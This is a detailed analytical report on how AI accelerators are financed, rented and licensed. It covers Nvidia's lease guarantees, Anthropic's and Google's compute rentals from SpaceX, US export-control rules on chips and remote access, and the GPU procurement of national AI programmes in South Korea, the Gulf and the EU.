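Borrowing has become harder since July. By 19 November, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15 percent, according to the analyst Nick Patience. At that rate, the same loan would cost $134 million a year. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). He was promoting SpaceX as a safer company to rent from than the neoclouds, but the bond yields suggest he was at least partly right.

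The renter suffers too if its provider can't borrow. Patience reports that Anthropic may now end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a neocloud that missed a deadline for leasing its data centre. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another neocloud, Nscale, depends on finance that Nscale has yet to find. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or carries a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, so it has some time to find replacements.

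### Nvidia's price floor for neoclouds

Nvidia offers neoclouds a backstop so that they can borrow without a customer committed for five years. It promises to rent the GPUs itself at an agreed price if nobody else will pay more. The promise typically lasts six years, and in return Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the agreed price.

In Nishball and colleagues' example, a neocloud rents out GB300s at $6.75 an hour in the first year, and Nvidia's floor is $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40 percent of the $3.07 difference, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52. On 100,000 GPUs, Nvidia would earn about $1.1 billion that year on top of what it made selling the chips.

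The neocloud's annual return is 25.4 percent in this example, compared with 40.7 percent if it could rent out the same GPUs without a backstop. If it has to fall back on Nvidia, its return is around zero or slightly negative, but it can still repay its lender, so the lender is relying on Nvidia's credit. SemiAnalysis, which published the example, sells price data and advice to GPU lenders and so benefits if this market grows. The arithmetic is sound, but rents may fall faster than the example assumes.

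The neoclouds Sharon AI and Firmus were among the first to adopt the model. NVIDIA says that Sharon AI is deploying up to 40,000 GB300s and that Firmus is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 GPUs. The intended customers include start-ups, research organisations and regional AI companies.

Nvidia had already supported a neocloud by renting from it. In 2025 it agreed to lease back its own chips from Lambda, in which it was also an investor, for $1.5 billion. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes $1.5B deal to lease back GPUs from Lambda* describes the larger part as a $1.3 billion, four-year lease of 10,000 servers. That comes to about $3.70 an hour each, which is implausibly low for a server with eight GPUs, so the "servers" are probably single GPUs. RCR Wireless attributes the deal to the chip shortage, though Nvidia could have kept some of its own chips for the computing it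 needs. The lease also made Nvidia Lambda's largest customer as Lambda prepared to sell shares to the public.

Nvidia also gives its buyers more time to pay. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, according to Tunguz (2026). At that quarter's revenue, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit.

### The Ohio site and the $118 billion ceiling

In August 2026 Nvidia reserved a site for OpenAI at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio and agreed to support OpenAI's 20-year leases there. The campus will initially have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that AI developers often grow faster than their credit history allows, so they can't secure land, power and buildings alone. Nvidia guarantees defined parts of the lease and power payments, and a residual value. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's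 systems, with limited exceptions.

Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantee at the site is $105 billion. It expects each generation of chips installed there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of about 72 percent, the first generation alone could earn it $108 billion to $144 billion before overheads, enough to cover the guarantee. But OpenAI has to buy the chips first, and if it ran into trouble early, Nvidia could lose the sales and still have to pay under the guarantee.

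In late August Nvidia reported that it could owe at most $108.5 billion under all its guarantees. Colette Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research, broke this down into $105 billion for Ohio and $3.5 billion for neoclouds' data-centre leases. By November the maximum had risen to $118 billion, though Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). If the Ohio figure is unchanged, the other guarantees nearly quadrupled to about $13 billion in three months.

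Kress had also announced support for nearly 2 gigawatts for another leading AI developer, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). On the Ohio terms, this support would add about $49 billion, so the November figure probably doesn't include it.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a larger total, which probably includes capacity that Nvidia has promised to rent if necessary. Nvidia's August report also lists $56 billion of cloud capacity and leases intended for customers. Together with the $108.5 billion of guarantees, that makes $164.5 billion.

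In November Kress clarified when the support applies. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that OpenAI gets the guarantee only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Patience says neoclouds must have their own financing and running capacity. Kress also said Nvidia would be selective about future deals, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

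The Ohio guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, as each data centre becomes ready for use. It therefore protects a lender if the tenant stops paying for a finished building, but not if the builder runs out of money during construction. A neocloud with an Nvidia backstop still needs someone to take the construction risk, which will be expensive at current interest rates.

### Anthropic's rental of 325,000 GPUs

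SpaceX disclosed on 20 May 2026, in the registration statement for its share sale, that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to rent computing capacity. The fee was lower in May and June 2026, while SpaceX brought the capacity into service (quoted in Willison, 2026). A revised version of the statement gave the number of Nvidia GPUs as about 325,000 (robonomics, *SpaceX*). Bloomberg put the total payments over the full term at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

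Anthropic had committed to much less than that. SpaceX's final prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quotes, allowed either side to give 90 days' notice after the first three months. The firm commitment was therefore

*6 months × $1.25 billion = $7.5 billion,*

or slightly less because of the reduced fees at the start. That is a sixth of the headline figure.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since replaced these terms. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December under two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other, so they could end as soon as early April and the end of May 2027. Anthropic has not said how the monthly fee is divided between the agreements, so the table below shows the possible range by assigning nearly all of it to one or the other.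 Google's terms come from Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors.

| Rental from SpaceX | Monthly fee | Headline total | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | about $7.5 billion |
| Google, from October | $0.92 billion | about $30 billion | about $5.5 billion |
| Anthropic, October terms | $3.1 billion | up to $120.5 billion | $12 billion to $19 billion from December |

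Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $5.30 per GPU-hour and Google paid about $11.50. Anthropic's rate may be lower because much of its capacity is in Colossus 1, which has older chips.

Musk said of the original deal that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the SEC that the shortage would make it easy to find other customers for the capacity. SpaceX was in a strong position in June, but it is now more exposed because rents have begun to fall and one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

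Smaller developers can get similar terms. Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, rents GB300s in Colossus 2 and can leave on 90 days' notice after three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, which now pays SpaceX to use Nvidia's chips.

### Speed against control

Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal on 6 May and was receiving capacity that month. A buyer of 100,000 Rubins may wait more than a year for the last of them, even if its building is ready. For a developer losing customers because it lacks computing power, the faster start from renting can easily justify a higher rent. Patience cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

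Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its leased facilities open.

A short notice period is also a risk for the renter. A developer given 90 days' notice could copy its data elsewhere in that time, but it is unlikely to find another 325,000 GPUs. If the notice came during a long training run, the developer might have to finish it on a much smaller cluster. A renter should therefore ask for a longer notice period for the provider than for itself, or at least the right to finish any run already under way.

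A customer that rents a cluster also has to trust the company that runs it. That company decides who can enter the data centre and when maintenance happens, and it may be a competitor. SpaceX, for example, develops models that compete with Anthropic's and Google's. Encryption and separate networks reduce the risk of theft, but they can't stop the owner from switching the machines off. A commercial developer may accept that risk for a year, but a government that plans to train on confidential data probably should not. If the provider is subject to US law, the government also has to consider the rules on renting to foreign customers.

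### Whether vendor credit widens access

Nvidia's credit has probably helped some smaller developers get GPUs. Lenders mostly finance clusters for hyperscalers and a few large AI developers unless there is a backstop. A backstop lets a neocloud offer one-year contracts to customers whose own credit would not support a loan. Tunguz finds that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13 percent in the July quarter and its sales to everyone else by 25 percent. That difference fits Nvidia's account, though some of it would have existed without the credit.

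Kress rejects the charge of circular financing. "We're not making loans," she said in August, adding that independent investors assess each deal, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. That is true of the backstops, but Nvidia has agreed to carry the main risk of the projects these investors assess, so they have less reason to ask whether anyone will want the GPUs in year four.

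OpenAI's site accounts for $105 billion of the $118 billion in guaranteed money, or 89 percent, so most of that money is not going to small developers.

A customer's dependence on the chip vendor varies greatly with the contract. A start-up that rents from a backstopped neocloud for a year can then move to Google's TPUs if its software runs on them, but the neocloud has to keep renting out Nvidia GPUs for about six years and share the proceeds. OpenAI has accepted a 20-year lease on a site where it can install almost nothing but Nvidia's systems, so it will have little bargaining power there over the price of each new generation. A developer without strong credit can reasonably start with a short rental from a backstopped neocloud. Accepting a vendor's guarantee on a building is a much bigger decision, and the developer should at least negotiate the right to install other chips when the first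 generation wears out.

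## Export licences and government claims on supply

A foreign buyer with an allocation from Nvidia, a finished site and the money may still need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS rules cover chips made abroad with American software or machinery, even if they never pass through the United States. That includes everything TSMC makes for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

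### Which chips, places and owners need a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A Rubin GPU performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is at least

*17,500 × 8 = 140,000.*

The main US export control on data-centre chips starts at a total processing performance of 4,800, which is low enough to cover every accelerator that a developer would choose for a frontier cluster. An H100 is rated at about 15,800.

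Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the locations of the buyer and its owner. BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and Macau is treated the same way. In the table, "Chinese" refers to all of them.

| Buyer of Rubin GPUs | Licence |
|---|---|
| Company in France or Japan with no Chinese parent | Not needed |
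| Company in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Qatar | Needed |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needed since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US |
| Company in China | Needed, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Chinese-owned company in any other country | Needed, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
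| Data centre anywhere that will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Needed since 19 November 2026, with each case judged separately |

BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that who owns a buyer matters wherever the buyer is located. The guidance also lets "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using their existing chips until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

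A Chinese company can have a better chance of getting an export licence for older chips if it plans to use them in China rather than abroad. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, allows case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to users in China. If the same company wanted the chips for a subsidiary in Thailand, BIS would presume that the application should be denied.

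BIS shares licensing decisions with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations require them to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president. But the 90-day count pauses while US officials inspect the buyer or seek assurances from its government, and they would probably do both for a 100,000-GPU order. A licence normally lasts four years, which is long enough for deliveries spread over 14 or even 28 months.

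Some export policy is set above the level of the licensing officers. BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign government that wants to change the policy, not just get one application approved, will have to persuade the White House as well as the licensing officers.

### The diffusion rule and its country caps

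The Biden administration wanted to ration accelerators across most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from hostile users while giving buyers that accepted security conditions access to large clusters. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

The rule set no cap for the US and 18 close allies and kept chips from countries such as China. Nearly every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, was capped at 790 million TPP through 2027. That is enough for about 50,000 H100s but only about 5,600 Rubins. A cluster of 100,000 Rubins has 14 billion TPP, nearly 18 times the cap.

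A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap, and a company that passed a security review could eventually buy the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in a country. Even 320,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 36,000 Rubins, so a national developer outside the allied group could not have built this cluster by the end of 2027.

BIS announced in May 2025, just before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. India, Poland and Switzerland therefore have no cap today. The episode also shows that a limit fixed in computing power becomes outdated quickly when each generation of chips is several times faster than the last.

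### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best GPUs could rent them in another country. BIS had decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

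BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. For Rubins, that is

*12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = about 86 GPUs,*

or slightly more than one rack. The same threshold allows about 760 H100s. An operator with 100,000 Rubins would cross it by renting a tenth of one percent of them to a Chinese company.

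Splitting the customer between two buildings may not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network. Under US export law, "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator that ignores obvious warning signs can still break the rule.

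In practice, an operator in Norway or Malaysia now has to do the following:

- It has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and whether the customer resells computing power, because the rule covers indirect access too.
- It needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose.
- If it was already serving them before the rule appeared, it must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

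The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

The burden should be light for a national developer that uses the whole cluster itself. It is heavier for one that planned to rent out spare GPUs to help pay for the project, particularly in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies are natural customers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on both the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

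Designing an accelerator domestically does not avoid the controls either. TSMC and the packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. A Gulf or Malaysian programme that sent its own design to TSMC could therefore face the same licensing question as one that bought Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

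### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

The US has controlled HBM separately since December 2024, under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control starts at a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, which together carry about 2,800 gigabytes per second if each runs at 11 gigabits per second. On a 150-square-millimetre die, that is nearly 19 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than nine times the threshold.

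The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to stacks sold separately to Chinese buyers, including those SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. Once a stack is inside a GPU package, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses the whole GPU instead, and HBM smugglers have exploited this distinction.

The November rule's new control on data centres doesn't cover HBM sold separately from accelerators, which makes sense because data centres don't buy it that way. Buyers in France or Saudi Arabia will therefore rarely deal with the HBM rules directly. The rules may help them slightly, because stacks that the makers can't sell to China remain available for other customers' accelerators.

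### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is close to writing some of these controls into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it the same week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it before it becomes law.

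The bill contains three export measures, which The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips of Blackwell's class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act, in the form its sponsors introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location.
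- The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, such as the machines the Dutch company ASML sells.

BIS already presumes that it will refuse Blackwell sales to China, so the Overwatch Act would change little at first. It would mainly prevent this or the next administration from relaxing the policy, as was done for the H200. The Chip Security Act may matter more for buyers in other countries. A government that trained models on confidential data would have to accept hardware that transmits its location, though it would have little reason to object if the hardware transmitted nothing else.

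The measures gained support after Jensen Huang testified to the Senate in early December. Senators questioned him about Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer in Singapore. A federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies.

### First call for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2025, would have added priority for American customers to the export licensing rules for advanced chips. Before selling these chips to a country of concern, a vendor would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy them first, that none of those customers was still waiting, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

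The Senate included the proposal in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. The Business Times reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with the White House's backing. The proposal isn't among the three chip measures in this year's bill, so American buyers have no general legal priority today.

Supporters of the bill argued that American companies and universities should not have to wait for scarce chips while the US's main rival receives them. Microsoft and Amazon backed it, according to The Wall Street Journal, though as two of Nvidia's largest customers they stood to gain from it. Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers of chips to serve foreign ones. It said the bill would address a problem that doesn't exist and would restrict competition worldwide.

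Nvidia's first point is hard to reconcile with its own statements about supply. If customers want about $103 billion more than it can deliver next year, many American buyers are presumably waiting, and some of the chips sold abroad could have gone to them. But Nvidia is right that a rule limited to China would free very little supply, because the $700 million of RTX Pro 5500 GPUs that Chinese buyers reportedly expect equals 0.7 percent of that shortfall.

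Giving American customers priority over all foreign buyers would be far more serious. If Nvidia had to fill every American order first, and those orders exceeded what it could make, it could export nothing until the shortage ended. A national developer in an allied country might then receive no chips, even if it needed no licence. Congress has not come close to passing such a rule, but governments planning for 2028 would be wise to watch for one.

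The January rule on H200s already contains a narrow version of the priority. The exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from American users. The vendor's shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of its shipments of that product to US users, so if it has delivered 100,000 H200s in the US, at most 50,000 can go to China. Nvidia could most easily meet these conditions with the H200s it already had in stock, because new ones would need HBM and packaging that could be used for other GPUs.

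### Licences in return for investment and security

The US government has also used licences to obtain money and promises. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds. Every shipment must go to an American laboratory for testing before export. Because this brings the chips into the US, the government can collect its share as an import duty.

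The Gulf states are the best example of a negotiated licence. The UAE's agreement went through these stages:

1. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had agreed by 2024 to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. This helped it win an investment from Microsoft, backed by assurances to both governments.
2. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to tighten its own rules against diversion and to fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.
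3. In October 2025 the first licences under the agreement went to American companies operating in the UAE, Bloomberg reported, after the UAE had made concrete investment plans. They did not cover G42.
4. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, subject to security and reporting requirements.

G42 waited about six months after the announcement, twice the standard 90 days, despite support from both heads of state. Washington allowed chips run by American operators before it allowed locally owned ones, presumably because it found American companies easier to supervise.

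This route is expensive. The Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to have an American counterpart of similar size, so a government on the same terms would need to fund a second site. For a cluster of 100,000 Rubins, that could cost another $18.5 billion. The government would get a share in the data centre for its money, but few governments could raise that much.

Defenders of these conditions can fairly argue that countries that want the most sensitive American technology should help protect it. The investment conditions are harder to defend on security grounds, because paying for construction in the United States does not make a country better at preventing smuggling. They also favour wealthy states over poorer ones with equally good security.

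### The vendor and the government as gatekeepers

A foreign buyer may need approval from both Nvidia and the US government, which have different priorities. Nvidia wants sales, reliable payment and loyal customers. According to Eastmoney, it said on its November call that it charges uniform prices and looks first at whether a customer's site and funding are ready. The government wants to keep computing power from China and, increasingly, to attract investment. BIS could therefore refuse a licence because of who owns the buyer, even if the buyer's funding and site satisfy Nvidia.

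Nvidia answers to its shareholders, and competition authorities can act if it abuses its position, but it owes a new customer very little. It does not have to publish its queue, explain why another buyer came first or decide by a set date. A buyer it turns away can try AMD, rent from a cloud provider or take an older chip, and often the refusal only delays the buyer.

BIS has clearer procedures. It publishes its rules, has a deadline for deciding applications and must explain an intended refusal, after which the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can appeal against a refusal within the Commerce Department. But Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirement for public comment and from most court review of agency decisions. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, as did the November rule, with comments to follow. Congress, where foreign buyers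 have no representation, can overrule BIS and may soon do so through the defence bill.

When chips leave the US, only a party in the US can apply for the export licence, so the applicant is usually the vendor or server maker rather than the buyer. That company knows the procedure well, but it has other customers for the same GPUs and may not push hard for one difficult application. A foreign company can apply itself when chips move between two countries outside the US.

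A refusal from BIS is also harder to get round. Switching from Nvidia to AMD or Google does not help, because the same rules cover all their accelerators. A buyer without Chinese ownership can still rent computing power inside the US, but it then trains its models under American jurisdiction. It could also buy from Huawei, if Huawei had enough chips to sell. A government, unlike a company, can negotiate directly with Washington, as the UAE did.

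The greatest practical risk is a change of policy between the order and the last delivery. A Malaysian company that ordered 100,000 Rubin GPUs in the summer of 2026 needed no licence at the time. Since 19 November it has needed one for every GPU that had not yet shipped, apart from certain consignments already on their way. If its contract had a take-or-pay minimum of 80,000 GPUs and no exception for a refused licence, it could owe $4.4 billion for chips that its supplier could not legally ship. A buyer that needs a licence, or could soon need one, should make its deposit and minimum purchase conditional on licence approval.

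## What national programmes have obtained so far

Most of the accelerators that governments have announced since early 2025 are not yet running. Public researchers and national developers (governments or bodies they fund to train large models under national control) have mainly received orders of 5,000 to 25,000 chips, many of them one or two generations old.

Announced chips may never be ordered, and a company may use delivered chips only for its own business, so a national developer also needs access to the chips.

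### South Korea

South Korea has the most detailed public record. On 31 October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that Korean buyers would install more than 260,000 of its GPUs over several years. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get about 50,000, and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, would get 60,000. Companies would therefore get about 80 percent of the total. Some of Naver's GPUs are RTX PRO 6000s, which have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and are a poor choice for training a frontier model.

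Nvidia confirmed the plan in November 2026, but the number was now "up to" 260,000 GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). The South Korean government intends to buy 35,000 of its 50,000 GPUs directly and get the other 15,000 through a new National AI Computing Center, but it has bought far fewer so far.

| State purchase | GPUs for state use | Status in early December 2026 |
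|---|---|---|
| 2025 extra budget | 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s | Delivered |
| 2026 budget | 4,360 B300s and 2,016 Rubins | 480 B300s on trial with users, Rubins due in the first half of 2027 |
| 2027 plan | About 10,000 Rubins | Not yet ordered |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 AI chips | Under construction, due in 2028 |

South Korea's science ministry published its 2026 tender on 12 March and, for the first time, let foreign companies bid, according to Choi (최, 2026) in *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*. In June it chose three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, to install and run 9,704 GPUs. Kim (김, 2026), in *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행*, puts the budget at 2.08 trillion won, or about $1.5 billion. The companies can use 3,328 of the B300 GPUs for their own services. The rest are for research, government projects and Korean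 foundation models, the large general-purpose models the state wants local companies to develop.

The first B300s reached outside users on 30 October, less than eight months after the tender. The ministry had promised to start service by the end of the year and has only partly done so, because the trial covers 480 GPUs and full service will begin in 2027. Choi (최, 2026), in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*, reports that small companies, universities and research institutes each get 8 to 32 GPUs free for 43 days. That is enough to test the service but not to train a large model.

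The official totals are hard to compare because the ministry counts newer chips as B200 equivalents. It had aimed to buy 15,000 B200s in 2026 but instead chose 9,704 GPUs, which it counts as about 19,000 B200s. In November the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest by early 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*).

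The GPUs from the 2025 budget are equivalent to only about 9,000 B200s, so the minister's figure must include much of the 2026 order, possibly including Rubins that have not shipped. Early 2027 also looks too soon for all 50,000, because the government plans to buy another 10,000 Rubins in 2027 and the computing centre will not be complete until 2028.

The 2027 purchase would cost about 4 trillion won, according to Choi (최, 2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*. That is roughly $290,000 per GPU, compared with $126,000 per GPU at Bernstein's price for a full rack. The budget probably also covers installation and operation, and memory has become more expensive. A government that planned from Nvidia's chip price alone would badly underestimate the cost.

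Only 51.8 percent of South Korea's 10,104 government-backed GPUs were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites industry sources. That left about 4,900 idle, although a vice minister said in November that 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). The government had divided the total among 215 projects, an average of 47 each. Small projects often need their GPUs only in bursts, which may explain some of the idle time.

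A joint company will build and run South Korea's national AI computing centre with money from the government, a public investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS. The company broke ground in August 2026 in Haenam, in the south-west. Seo (서, 2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*, reports that it will offer some computing power from an existing Samsung SDS data centre starting in 2027.

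The companies' 210,000 GPUs are harder to track. *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져* (권, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hyundai was building its system of 50,000 Blackwells, while SK Telecom and Naver were working on much larger sites. It gives no delivery figures. After Huang resigned, Elon Musk claimed that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements that might not survive without Huang. Huang's return makes this risk less worrying, but an industry official told Nam that verbal promises may still need checking.

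### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE's programme began as an agreement between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 leads the project with American partners. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. Under the 2025 plan, G42 builds it and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

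The first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus were due in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the two buildings for this capacity were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, the testing of power and cooling before normal use. The builders have therefore nearly met the 2026 date, but neither report mentions installed chips.

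In November 2025, G42 received a US licence to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That many would need about 70 megawatts, a third of what the buildings can supply, if each used as much power as the B300s added at Abilene in November. OpenAI, Oracle or another American company will probably fill much of the remaining capacity. The UAE could then host a very large cluster while its own developers control only part of it.

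Microsoft already runs GPUs elsewhere in the country. It said in November 2025 that it had accumulated GPUs equivalent to 21,500 A100s, or roughly 7,000 H100s, and had licences for more. Microsoft owns these machines and sells access to them through its cloud.

The later stages of the campus are less certain. The UAE now plans to replace the single site with smaller, hardened ones after Iran named the campus as a target, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The full campus would also need electricity equivalent to a quarter of the UAE's present demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

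In Saudi Arabia, Humain signs agreements directly with vendors. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The two companies later raised the plan to up to 600,000 GPUs. Humain's US licence allows it to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, the same limit as G42's and about 6 percent of the 600,000. The licence does not show how many chips Humain has ordered or received.

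### The European Union

The EU wants seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. In early 2025 it had planned four or five. It opened bidding on 30 July 2026, so no operator has yet signed with a chip vendor under the programme. Private companies will build the sites with partial public funding. The European Commission hopes €10 billion of public money will attract another €20 billion from investors, according to *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

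Only about €1 billion of this money has been committed, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The €10 billion includes contributions from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

Even the full €30 billion looks far too small for the stated number of chips. It comes to about $4.9 billion per site, while a site with 100,000 Rubins would cost around $18.5 billion. The money would pay for about 26,000 Rubins at each site, or about 63,000 of the older B300s, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $7.8 billion for the 100,800 B300s at Abilene. The bidders will have to bring in much more private money, build in stages or install fewer chips.

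The EU has been more successful with smaller public machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. The EU and German governments paid for it, Jülich runs it, and it opened in September 2025. It is also used for other kinds of science, so an AI developer cannot expect to have the whole machine for months at a time.

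### India, the United Kingdom and Japan

Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, the Indian government pays up to 40 percent of the cost of using GPUs that private cloud companies buy and run. Start-ups and researchers can rent a GPU for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The original target was 10,000 GPUs. Companies had offered more than 18,000 by January 2025 and about 38,000 by the end of that year, mostly H100s and other chips older than Blackwell.

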